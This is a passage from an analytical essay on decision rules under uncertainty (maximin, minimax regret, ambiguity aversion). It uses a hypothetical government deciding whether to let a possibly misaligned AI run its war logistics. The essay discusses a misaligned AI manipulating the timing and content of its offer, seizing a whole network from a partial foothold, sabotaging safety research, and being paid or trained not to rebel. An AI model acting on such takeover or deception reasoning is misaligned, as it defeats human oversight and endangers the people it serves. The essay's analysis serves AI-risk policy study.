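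Sunstein compares an option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with one that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first. Sunstein would accept that choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. He also sees little reason to ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and could at worst lose $10 million. He would even consider maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, when the worst outcomes are about equally bad.

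In the war example, the catastrophe is 40 points worse than defeat, and refusing the AI's help gives up a possible gain of 60 points. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. The example meets only the first condition, so his conditions count against using maximin here, even though the probability of misalignment is unknown.

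Comparing 60 and 40 directly has a problem, however. In a choice with two states and one safe option, the possible gain from accepting exceeds the possible loss exactly when accepting has the higher expected value at even odds. A government that simply compared the two numbers would therefore reach the same decision as one that treated the two states as equally likely, a practice Sunstein rejects as arbitrary. He calls his method crude and leaves room for judgement, so he is not committed to a simple comparison. But anyone who gives the 40 more weight than the 60 has to explain why.

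He also considers what happens when someone applies maximin repeatedly. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser disasters, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening, all of them expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it would spend so much on the possible catastrophes that it might have nothing left to prevent the lesser disasters, even the likely ones. A government that refused every useful technology with a catastrophic worst case could lose wars it would otherwise have won.

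Sunstein does not conclude that maximin is irrational. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he accepts that people will sometimes take too many. Elster defended applying maximin to nuclear power, and Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for precaution. Sunstein now finds both examples out of date, which is a reason for caution about any list of technologies considered too dangerous to use.

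### Precaution in the law on AI

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and observe that existing rules mostly deal with narrower problems, such as privacy and consumer safety. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and together with the human right to life it requires states to regulate AI before scientists agree on how large the risk is.

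The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still in dispute, so other lawyers could agree that the danger exists but deny that anyone is obliged to act on it.

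Even if they are right, the obligation would not require the government to refuse. The government could meet a duty to reduce a risk by restricting what an AI system controls, and people who would die in a defeat also have a right to life. In a related objection, Sunstein argued in 2005 that a strong precautionary principle, one that applies to any possible risk, prohibits both acting and failing to act, because each carries risks. Defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually unequal. They also accept that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. The government would have to show that refusing meets this standard, which would require comparing a certain defeat with a possible catastrophe.

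### Is a misaligned AI an opponent?

One argument for maximin applies to AI but not to most other technologies, because a misaligned AI could respond to our choices as an opponent would. The rule comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If your opponent can see your move before replying, they will pick the reply that is worst for you, so each move is worth only its worst outcome. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald applied this reasoning to decisions in which nature takes the opponent's place. The usual criticism is that nature does not try to harm anyone, and a river is no more likely to rise because a town has spent less on flood defences.

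A misaligned AI would know that the government had accepted its help, and could then choose what to do with the depots and factories under its control. If its aims were directly opposed to the government's, it would choose whatever was worst for the government.

But this argument applies only to the government's uncertainty about what a misaligned AI would do after the victory. The AI has yet to make that choice, so treating it as an opponent is a reason to expect the worst if it is misaligned, and the table already accounts for this by assigning that case a value of 0. Whether the AI is misaligned was settled before it made the offer, and the government's decision won't change it. Treating the AI as an opponent therefore doesn't justify ignoring the case in which the AI is aligned and the government wins.

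A misaligned AI might also have influenced the government's decision. It could have waited until the army was desperate, and it chose which part of the plan to show the generals. If the ministers suspect this, they should trust the evidence less and perhaps raise their estimate of the probability of misalignment. That would change the result of an expected-value calculation, but it would not show that the probability is irrelevant.

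### Different aims need not be opposed aims

The argument also assumes that a misaligned AI would want what is worst for its user, but Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* offers the guess that the aims of misaligned AIs would mostly be "more orthogonal than diametric" to human values. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, for example, would gain nothing from human suffering as such.

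An AI whose aims are unrelated to the government's can still be dangerous. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would want the land, metal and energy that people need to live. The two could fight over these resources, and the result for the government could be as bad as if the AI hated it. But because the AI doesn't hate the government, both might prefer a bargain to a fight.

Redwood Research describes one such bargain. An AI company would offer a misaligned AI money to use for its own purposes, paid through a foundation set up to represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had done so. The proposal is meant for early systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Such an AI would expect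 more capable successors, possibly with different aims, to replace it, so its best prospect could be a share of a future run by humans.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates what a bargain might cost. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that a failed one would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will cooperate only for more than half of what it could win, which might mean more than half the universe. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to be risk averse about resources. In its example, the utility of wealth of w dollars is

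u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility, u, can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns, so a rebellion with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised, it will cooperate when 0.51 × u(x) is more than 0.5, which requires x to be at least about $394.

The bargain depends most on trust. The AI must think people are more likely to pay for its cooperation than its rebellion is to succeed. If its chance of success rises to 95 per cent and its confidence in being paid rises to 96 per cent, the price increases only to about $457. But if it is 95 per cent sure of winning and 90 per cent sure of being paid, no amount of money will be enough. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be in this position.

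The government in the example may be too. Before the handover, the AI might need the government's cooperation, but after the victory it would control the army's supplies and communications, which would make rebelling much easier. The AI also has reason to doubt the promises of a government that may not exist in two months. And the government probably did not train the system, so it can't assume that the AI is risk averse. Forethought offers methods for training risk aversion and reasons to think they could work, but has not shown that they do.

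Suppose the two sides reach a bargain anyway. If a misaligned AI keeps the bargain, the government wins but has to make the payment. We value that outcome at 90, which is again a made-up number.

| | The AI is aligned | The AI is misaligned and keeps the bargain | The AI is misaligned and breaks the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept with a bargain | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin still recommends refusing, because accepting could still yield 0. It would recommend accepting only if the AI could not break the bargain. For a government that follows expected value, even an unreliable bargain can justify accepting. If a misaligned AI would keep its word half the time, accepting is worth 45 even when the government is certain that the AI is misaligned, while refusing is worth 40. If the probability of misalignment is 0.7, the top of the government's range, accepting is better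 if a misaligned AI has a one-in-six chance of keeping its word.

If the game is not zero-sum, the government should try to predict what a misaligned AI would do, based on its goals and what else it could get. Assuming the worst would be a mistake if the AI had a good reason to do something else.

### The worst outcome of refusing

Maximin's recommendation depends on the assumption, used so far, that the worst outcome of refusing is a defeat worth 40. Sunstein warns that avoiding one worst case can create other risks, and the government might list several that refusing would create.

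| Worst outcome listed for refusing | Value | Worst outcome of accepting | What maximin recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat on the terms the government expects | 40 | 0 | Refuse |
| The enemy accepts the AI's help, and the AI causes the same catastrophe | 0 | 0 | Neither option over the other |
| The enemy exterminates the population, which the government considers worse than the catastrophe | −10 | 0 | Accept |

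The ministers could move from the first row to the last without learning anything new about the AI, just by thinking of a worse way to lose the war. If a colleague then imagined an even worse outcome of accepting, such as an AI that kept people alive in misery, maximin would recommend refusing again.

Even a disaster unrelated to the choice can change what maximin recommends. Suppose a comet might destroy the country whatever the government does, and that this outcome has a value of 0. Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin no longer favours refusing. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the comet has the same result for both options. A common repair, called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. It would recommend refusing despite the comet, but it would still recommend accepting if extermination were on the list of possible outcomes.

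Gardiner requires threats to be realistic in order to exclude far-fetched outcomes. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability to be very low. Suppose the ministers decide to ignore anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. Under maximin, they should then accept the AI's help if they put the chance of extermination after a defeat at 1 in 900, but refuse it if they put the chance at 1 in 1,100. They could not defend either estimate with much confidence, and they turned to maximin to avoid relying on such estimates.

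## Minimax regret: choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall

Like maximin, minimax regret needs no probability of misalignment, but it gives weight to victory, which maximin ignores. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, whether or not anyone feels regret. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

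If the AI is aligned, accepting is best and yields 100, so refusing has a regret of 100 − 40 = 60. If the AI is misaligned, refusing is best and yields 40, so accepting has a regret of 40 − 0 = 40.

| | Regret if the AI is aligned | Regret if the AI is misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the help | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Refuse the help | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The government should therefore accept. Maximin gave the opposite answer because it doesn't compare the two options within each state. If the AI is aligned, refusing leads to defeat instead of a victory worth 60 more, which is a bigger loss than the 40 lost by accepting if the AI is misaligned.

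### Why the rule acts as if the odds were even

Let V, D and C again be the utilities of victory, defeat and catastrophe. The largest regret is D − C for accepting and V − D for refusing, so the rule is to accept when V − D is greater than D − C. The break-even probability is (V − D) / (V − C), and its denominator is the sum of these two differences, so the condition holds exactly when the break-even probability is above one half. In the running example it is 0.6, so the rule is to accept.

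Minimax regret compares possible gain with possible loss, as in the discussion of maximin, so a government using it makes the same choice as one that thinks misalignment exactly as likely as not. On the scale of 0 to 100, both would accept whenever defeat is worth less than 50, and neither would use evidence about the AI. Suppose investigators narrowed the probability of misalignment to between 0.90 and 0.95. Accepting would then be worth between 5 and 10 on average and refusing would still be worth 40, but a government using minimax regret would still accept. To take the evidence into account, it would need a version of the rule that calculates regret over a probability range.

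The two choosers can disagree if someone divides the states differently. If misalignment is split into two states, the chooser who treats all states as equally likely refuses the help. The split doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because accepting has a regret of 40 in each of the new states, so its largest regret is still 40. Minimax regret violates one of the four conditions in Gustafsson's theorem, that adding a new option must not change how two existing options compare.

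### Savage's and Manski's case for the rule

Savage introduced minimax regret in a 1951 paper, where he called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Savage's complaint that under maximin, people may keep behaving as if they knew nothing, no matter how much evidence they have.

A hypothetical test of the AI illustrates his point. Suppose an aligned AI passes the test 90 per cent of the time and a misaligned one passes it 10 per cent of the time, and the government considers accepting the help only if the AI passes. If the AI is misaligned, this policy yields 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36 on average, whereas refusing regardless of the result guarantees 40. Maximin therefore recommends ignoring the test and refusing the help, and would do so even if only one misaligned AI in a million passed.

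Minimax regret uses the test. Manski proved that in a choice between two options, the regret of a policy based on a test is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the loss from that choice. The policy's regret is 0.1 × 60 = 6 if the AI is aligned and 0.1 × 40 = 4 if it is misaligned. Its largest regret is 6, compared with 40 for accepting help regardless of the result. Manski finds the same contrast in medicine, where in common kinds of balanced clinical trial, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result, while maximin ignores the trial.

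Manski also values a small maximum regret because it guarantees that an option is close to the best available choice in every state, so the chooser loses little by not knowing which state is true. In the war example this guarantee is modest, since accepting can still fall 40 short, but refusing can fall even further short.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue that planners have another reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. If one scenario is disastrous under every option, maximin depends only on that scenario and picks whichever option is slightly less bad in it, even if that option is much worse in every other scenario. The comet that left maximin with no recommendation was such a disaster. Both options have zero regret in that scenario, so minimax regret still recommends accepting.

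Anderson and Zachary also tried both rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the odds and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret avoided most of maximin's excess cost. However, the test favours minimax regret because the scenarios were equally likely, and the rule tends to choose as if they were.

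### What Milnor and Stoye proved

Others have defended the rule by proving that only minimax regret meets a certain set of general requirements, or axioms. The mathematician John Milnor began this work in 1951. Some of his axioms are hard to dispute, such as preferring an option that is better in every state. The axioms that distinguish the rules from one another concern changes to the table that arguably should not matter.

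| Change to the table | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting one state into two identical ones | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Adding an option that nobody picks | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |

Suppose an ally promises aid worth 50 if the AI turns out to be misaligned, whatever the government has done. In the misaligned state, accepting now yields 50 and refusing yields 90. The worst payoff is therefore 50 for accepting and still 40 for refusing, so maximin switches to accepting. The regrets stay the same because the aid adds 50 to both payoffs in that state.

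Milnor's axioms for minimax regret include a weaker condition on new options: adding one must not change how the old options compare unless it is better than all of them in some state. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several later versions of the theory into one framework. In Anderson and Zachary's summary, one of his axioms is close to Milnor's condition, and another requires that when no option's outcome depends on the state, a new option can change the choice only by being chosen itself.

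These theorems show what the government would commit itself to by adopting minimax regret. Someone who thinks a rejected option should never affect the choice among the others will read them as a reason to avoid the rule.

### Taking part of the help

The AI's offer has so far been all or nothing. Suppose the government can instead put the AI in charge of part of its supply lines and communications, and that payoffs change in proportion to the share it hands over. A share s yields 40 + 60s if the AI is aligned and 40 − 40s if it is misaligned. The regret is 60(1 − s) in the first case and 40s in the second. A larger share lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

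60(1 − s) = 40s, which gives s = 0.6

The government takes 60 per cent of the help, which reduces its largest regret from 40 to 24. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski 2022) gives a general formula for such cases. For the war, the formula sets the share at (V − D) / (V − C), the same as the break-even probability.

Under minimax regret, a chooser who can split between two options always does so when neither dominates. The government would take none of the help under maximin. If its best guess at the probability of misalignment were 0.3, it would take all of the help under expected value, because that is worth 70 on average and a 60 per cent share is worth only 58. Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. His usual example is a planner who gives some patients one treatment and the rest another, so that a mistake about either treatment harms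 only some of them.

Help from an AI may not be divisible in this way. If a misaligned AI could use any share of the network to take over the rest, it would reduce the payoff to 0, so the regret would be 40 for every share above zero. If the AI is aligned, the regret is still 60(1 − s), which is at most 40 once the share reaches one third. Every share from one third upwards therefore has a largest regret of 40. The government would choose to hand over the whole network, since that yields more than the other shares if the AI is aligned and no less if it is misaligned. Before it settles for 60 per cent, the government needs to know whether an AI that controls 60 per cent of the depots could seize the rest.

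The government could also hedge with a lottery that gives it a 0.6 chance of accepting all the help. The calculation is the same as for a proportional share, and the expected regret is 24 in either state, even if a foothold is enough for a takeover. But because there is only one war, the government will have either accepted or refused all the help after the draw, and it can still fall 40 or 60 short.

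Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, raise a different problem, which is that the probabilities implied by a minimax choice depend on the payoffs. A standard way to find such a choice is to imagine a game in which Nature sets the probabilities to maximise the chooser's regret. Statisticians call these probabilities the least favourable prior. For the divisible offer, this prior is a 0.6 probability of misalignment, at which every share has the same expected value. If the enemy's terms were harsher, so that defeat was worth 20 instead of 40, the probability of misalignment implied by the government's choice would rise to 0.8, although harsher terms are no evidence about the AI.

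Lim and Park argue that choosers may want to abandon their plan once they see the data, because the least favourable prior need not match anything they believe. Lim and Park describe a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial met all of them. Ministers who decided in advance how much help to accept after each possible test result could also want to abandon their plan once they see the result.

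### An option nobody picks can change the choice

Suppose a diplomat proposes a third option: show the enemy the evidence against the AI and offer a truce so that both sides can deal with the AI. If the AI is misaligned, the evidence convinces the enemy and the truce is worth 70. If the AI is aligned, the enemy thinks the offer is a desperate bluff, and the government gets 10, which is worse than an ordinary defeat.

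| | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the help | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Refuse the help | 40 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Expose the AI | 10 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret now recommends refusing. Exposing the AI has the largest regret of the three options, so the government won't do it, but having that option reverses the choice between accepting and refusing. If accepting were compared with either of the other options alone, minimax regret would recommend accepting.

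The truce raises the best payoff in the misaligned state from 40 to 70, which adds 30 to the regret of both accepting and refusing in that state. The difference between them there is still 40. But the largest regret from accepting also rises by 30, because it occurs in that state, while the largest regret from refusing occurs in the other state and doesn't change. The recommendation therefore depends on the value of a truce that the government will not seek. The government should accept if the truce were worth 59 and refuse if it were worth 61.

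No estimate of the AI's trustworthiness would justify this refusal either. Accepting has the highest expected value if the probability of misalignment is below about 0.56, and exposing the AI does if the probability is higher. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example, in which no set of probabilities would justify the option that minimax regret selects.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Minimax regret is hard to modify to meet this objection. Anderson and Zachary prove that when there are at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and is immune to such reversals amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A government that turned to regret because it had no credible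 probabilities would then need them again.

### How defenders reply

Manski points out that Chernoff appealed only to his own intuition and did not explain why every reasonable rule must meet his condition. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we can't soundly judge a rule by such conditions without considering the context of the decision. Manski instead asks whether breaking the condition makes the chooser worse off. He observes that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other available option dominates it.

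This is true of refusing in the example, since accepting is worse if the AI is misaligned and exposing the AI is worse if it is aligned. But a lottery with a 0.4 chance of accepting and a 0.6 chance of exposing the AI would yield an average of 46 if the AI is aligned and 42 if it is misaligned, both better than the 40 from refusing. If the government is willing to use lotteries, it should add them to its options, and minimax regret would then no longer recommend refusing. If it is unwilling, Manski's guarantee holds for refusing, but it also held for accepting, so it gives no reason to switch from accepting to refusing.

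Defenders can also say that irrelevant options have less influence than the objection suggests. A result in *Maximin Safety* (2015) implies that adding a dominated option never changes a minimax-regret choice. For example, adding the option of refusing late, which yields 30 in either state, would leave all the regrets unchanged. The truce does change them, because it would be the best choice if the AI were misaligned, and a government that missed it would then have done worse than it could have.

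Stoye goes further and treats sensitivity to the menu as the behavioural sign that someone perceives ambiguity, so he expects it from a chooser who has no firm probabilities. This explains the sensitivity, but the ministers still have to decide whether the diplomat's idea belongs on the list.

### Who draws up the list

Infrastructure planners, who call the rule "least worst regret", have dealt with this problem in practice. Anderson and Zachary report proposals to use it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. The rule appeals to public bodies partly because their decisions can determine whether private firms succeed or fail, and a fixed procedure that doesn't use probabilities protects officials from accusations of favouritism.

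People can still game the procedure. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner chooses among projects X, Y and Z, whose costs are independent of each other. Minimax regret selects only Y when all three are on the list, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. A rival of the firm behind X could therefore keep X from being built by submitting Z, even though nobody would build Z either. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one, which limits the influence of extreme proposals. This doesn't help in the war, because the median version also recommends accepting when there are two options and refusing when the diplomat adds the third.

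The AI may itself propose the options. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study a principal who can choose only among projects that an agent with different preferences decides to reveal. If the agent can propose only one project, the principal minimises the largest possible regret by always approving a project that is good enough for the principal. Any other project should be approved with a probability that falls as the agent's gain from it rises. Rejecting a mediocre project loses its benefit, but the risk of rejection discourages the agent from hiding better ones. The principal does better by letting the agent propose several projects at once.

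The government could likewise ask the AI for several war plans and be most reluctant to approve those that give the AI the most control. But Guo and Shmaya assume that the principal can tell what a proposed project is worth, and the generals can't do this because they can't check the combined effect of a plan's steps.

The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the choice of options. In 2015 Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, weighing a cost of £49,000 for each extra megawatt of capacity against £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts, and that the other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it.

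The operator examined the issue in its 2017 report, and its recommendation for that year still stood. It was still using the rule when Anderson and Zachary wrote, although in 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule largely replaces the difficulty of choosing probabilities with the difficulty of choosing which extreme scenarios to include.

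The war example is just as sensitive. Suppose the only options are accepting and refusing, and an adviser describes a worse AI-caused catastrophe, valued at −21. The largest regret of accepting rises from 40 to 61, so the government should refuse. If the adviser valued the same catastrophe at −19, the government should still accept. As with maximin, the ministers can hardly decide whether to list such an outcome without some idea of how probable it is.

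## Ambiguity aversion: decide on a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret ignore what the government knows about the probability of misalignment, and expected value relies on a best guess that the government can't defend. Several intermediate rules use the whole probability range, 0.1 to 0.7. Economists developed most of them after Ellsberg's work on urns, to describe people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. Savage's theorem excludes this preference, but he had already wanted a way to model vagueness and indecision. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, quote him telling the philosopher Karl Popper in 1957 that he would adopt a good mathematical model of them if he knew of one, but that he despaired of finding it.

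### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Ellsberg also described a version with one urn instead of two, which makes it easier to see which principle people break when they avoid unknown odds. Of the urn's 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. A person chooses first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Prize if red | Prize if black | Prize if yellow |
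|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly choose A over B and D over C, in each case taking the bet with a known number of winning balls (30 for A and 60 for D). Let b and y be the probabilities of black and yellow. Preferring A to B implies that b is less than 1/3, but preferring D to C implies that b + y is more than 1/3 + y, so b is more than 1/3. No value of b meets both conditions.

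C and D are A and B with a $100 prize added for yellow. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, this prize should not affect the choice between the bets, since it is the same for both. But adding it changes which bet has known odds, and people who dislike ambiguity care about that.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known model of this attitude in 1989. The chooser values each option at its lowest expected utility across a set P of probabilities:

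V(option) = min over p in P of E_p[u]

Accepting the AI's help has an expected utility of 100(1 − p), which is 90 when the probability of misalignment is 0.1 and 30 when it is 0.7. Refusing has a utility of 40 whatever the probability. The government compares the lower value for accepting, 30, with 40 and refuses.

The same rule produces Ellsberg's pattern. Someone who thinks the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls would value A at $33 and B at $22, because there might be only 20 black balls. She would value D at $67 and C at $56, because there might be 40.

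The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single probability, and maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 1. Only the top of the range affects the government's decision. If investigators lowered the top from 0.7 to 0.55, accepting would be worth at least 45 and the government would accept. If they lowered only the bottom, from 0.1 to 0.001, it would still refuse. The rule doesn't always favour refusing. It could favour accepting if the main unknown were the consequences of defeat.

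The war example also shows how the rule conflicts with the sure-thing principle. Suppose an ally promises the government aid worth 50 in the misaligned state, whether it accepts or refuses. As under maximin, the government then switches from refusing to accepting. Accepting is now worth between 65 and 95 and refusing between 45 and 75, so accepting has the higher minimum. A defender of the rule can reply that the aid works as insurance. Without it, the value of accepting varied by 60 points across the range of probabilities, while the value of refusing was constant. With it, both vary by 30. Someone who dislikes depending on an unknown probability has a reason to care about that change, but anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle will think it a bad reason.

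### Weighting the worst against the best

Looking only at the lowest expected value is extreme, and a weighted version, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the highest. If α is the weight on the lowest, then

V(option) = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

For accepting, this is 30α + 90(1 − α), or 90 − 60α, which is more than 40 when α is less than five sixths. A government that gives the worst probability a weight of 0.6 values accepting at 54, so it accepts.

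The chief scientist's estimate also needed a weight of five sixths before averaging the experts' figures favoured refusing. The arithmetic is the same, but a cabinet that averages the experts weights them by how much it trusts them, while this rule gives the extra weight to whichever probability is worse for the option being valued. For example, with α at 0.6, a bet that pays 100 if the AI is aligned is worth 54, and a bet that pays 100 if it is misaligned is worth 34, because the low end of the range is worse for the second bet. The two values add up to 88, even though one of the bets must pay 100.

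A chooser with α at 0.5 counts as neutral towards ambiguity, but she values accepting at 60 rather than the 70 given by the best guess of 0.3. The model uses only the two ends of the range, so a best guess nearer one end doesn't affect this value.

### Staying with the default

The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that someone with a range of probabilities may simply be unable to rank some options. On his account, option a is better than option b only if

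E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(b)] for every p in P

The government's range includes probabilities above and below the break-even value of 0.6, so the government can't rank accepting and refusing. Bewley's status-quo rule keeps the default unless another option is better under every probability in the range, so the government refuses if refusing is the default.

Suppose instead that the AI already runs the depots and the ministers are deciding whether to remove it, with the same payoffs as before. Removing it isn't better under every probability in their range either, so they keep it. Two cabinets with the same evidence and aims would therefore make opposite choices because one of them was already using the AI.

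Still, inertia prevents one kind of loss. A government that felt free to pick either of two unranked options could switch from refusing, worth 40, to accepting, and then from accepting to a belated refusal, worth 39. It can't rank the options at either step, yet it ends up a point worse off. Economists call this a money pump. A government that follows the status-quo rule avoids it by never making the first switch.

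Hansen and Sargent describe a way to combine unanimity with a definite choice, based on work by Gilboa and others. Unanimity gives an incomplete ranking, which they call "mental preferences", and a second, complete ranking determines what the person does. Ministers could admit that they can't rank accepting and refusing on their evidence, and then refuse because maxmin expected utility favors refusing.

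### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The models so far treat every probability in the range as either in or out. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model in 2005 that gives each probability a weight, μ(p). The chooser works out the expected utility under each probability, transforms it with a function φ that flattens out as it rises, takes the weighted average, and converts the result back:

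V(option) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(p) φ(E_p[u]) )

Because φ flattens out, an expected utility below the average lowers the result more than one equally far above the average raises it. Suppose the government thinks 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely to be the right probability of misalignment, so that accepting is worth 90 or 30. With φ(x) = log x, the value of accepting is √(90 × 30), or about 52. The table shows this value under the log transform and two stronger ones, and how the values change if 0.1 gets a weight of two thirds.

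| Transform | 0.1 and 0.7 equally likely | 0.1 twice as likely as 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x (no aversion) | 60 | 70 |
| log x | 52 | 62 |
| −1/x | 45 | 54 |
| −1/x³ | 37 | 42 |

With equal weights, refusing is better only under the strongest aversion. But equal weights imply an average probability of 0.4, and the government's best guess is 0.3. The weights in the last column give an average probability of 0.3, and accepting is then better under all three transforms.

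The transform also has to match the utility scale. If the government uses the equivalent scale of 1, 3 and 6 for catastrophe, defeat and victory, and applies −1/x³ with equal weights, it values accepting at about 3.06 and refusing at 3, so it accepts. On the scale of 0 to 100, the same formula led it to refuse. Ministers therefore have to decide how their scale corresponds to the one in an experiment with money before they apply that experiment's transform to their own numbers.

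Hansen and Sargent derive a special case from a different idea. Imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the probabilities that are worse for the chooser, but who pays a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty's size is ξ, and the option's value works out as

V = −ξ log Σ μ(p) exp(−E_p[u] / ξ)

With equal weights on misalignment probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, accepting is worth 47 if the penalty ξ is 30 and 37 if it is 10. A very large ξ gives expected utility, and a very small ξ gives the worst case in the set. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the choice under this version, but ξ must be rescaled if the units of utility change.

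### The case for caution in public policy

Philosophers who defend ambiguity aversion in public policy argue that rationality doesn't require anyone to go beyond the evidence, which sometimes supports only a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has described warming of more than 2 degrees in one scenario as "likely", meaning a probability between 66 and 100 per cent. A policymaker with only a range of probabilities can calculate only a range of expected values. These philosophers hold that she may then give more weight to the lower values, since no principle requires her to weight both ends of the range equally.

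Their second argument applies only to people who decide for others. Officials should respect citizens' reasonable attitudes to their own prospects. In experiments, people choosing for themselves are commonly averse or indifferent to ambiguity and seldom like it. A modest degree of aversion is therefore a fair compromise among the people whose lives are at stake.

It also matters whether the harm would affect everyone at once. If a new treatment is certain to cure exactly one of two patients but nobody can say which, each patient faces ambiguity, while the health service knows that one will recover. An AI-caused catastrophe would affect everyone, so the government has no such certainty about the overall result.

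These arguments support the view that caution is permissible, but they justify less caution than the government would need to refuse. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst probability, it still accepts the offer. Its caution would make it willing to give up some value for better-known odds. It would value an AI with a known 0.4 chance of misalignment at 60, so it would give up as much as 6 points to swap the offer for that one.

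Defenders of ambiguity aversion admit that it conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle. Ambiguity-averse choosers may also want to abandon a plan once new evidence arrives. The defenders reply that several attractive principles of rationality can't all hold, so we have to give up either the permission to be cautious about unknown odds or the sure-thing principle. They think reasonable people can give up either one.

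### Letting the stakes set the range

A range of 0.1 to 0.7 may be sensible for a decision about a war but far too wide for a decision about one convoy. The decision theorist Brian Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley have developed an approach in which the chooser has several ranges, one inside another. The wider the range, the more confident she is that it contains the right probability. When the stakes are higher, she requires more confidence and so uses a wider range.

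The ranges below are again made up. The last column assumes payoffs in the same proportions as the war's, rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 100 and refusing is worth 40.

| Decision | Range | Lowest expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The AI routes one convoy | 0.25 to 0.35 | 65 |
| The AI supplies one division for a week | 0.2 to 0.5 | 50 |
| The AI directs all supply and communications | 0.1 to 0.7 | 30 |

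If the government combines these ranges with maxmin expected utility, it accepts the first two offers and refuses the third. Under any of the earlier models with one fixed range, it would treat all three alike. The approach fits the common view that a hunch is enough to choose a restaurant but not to convict someone of murder.

The ministers still have to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. This is a judgement about how cautious to be, which they can't get from evidence about the AI. They also have to order the probabilities by plausibility. A commenter on Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects that theories like Hill's assume such an ordering without justifying it. Vinding replies that if people can tell plausible probabilities from implausible ones, it would be surprising if they could only sort them into two groups. The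 cabinet can probably do better than that, since most ministers would say that 0.3 has more support than 0.69, even if they couldn't say how much more.

### How people treat unknown odds

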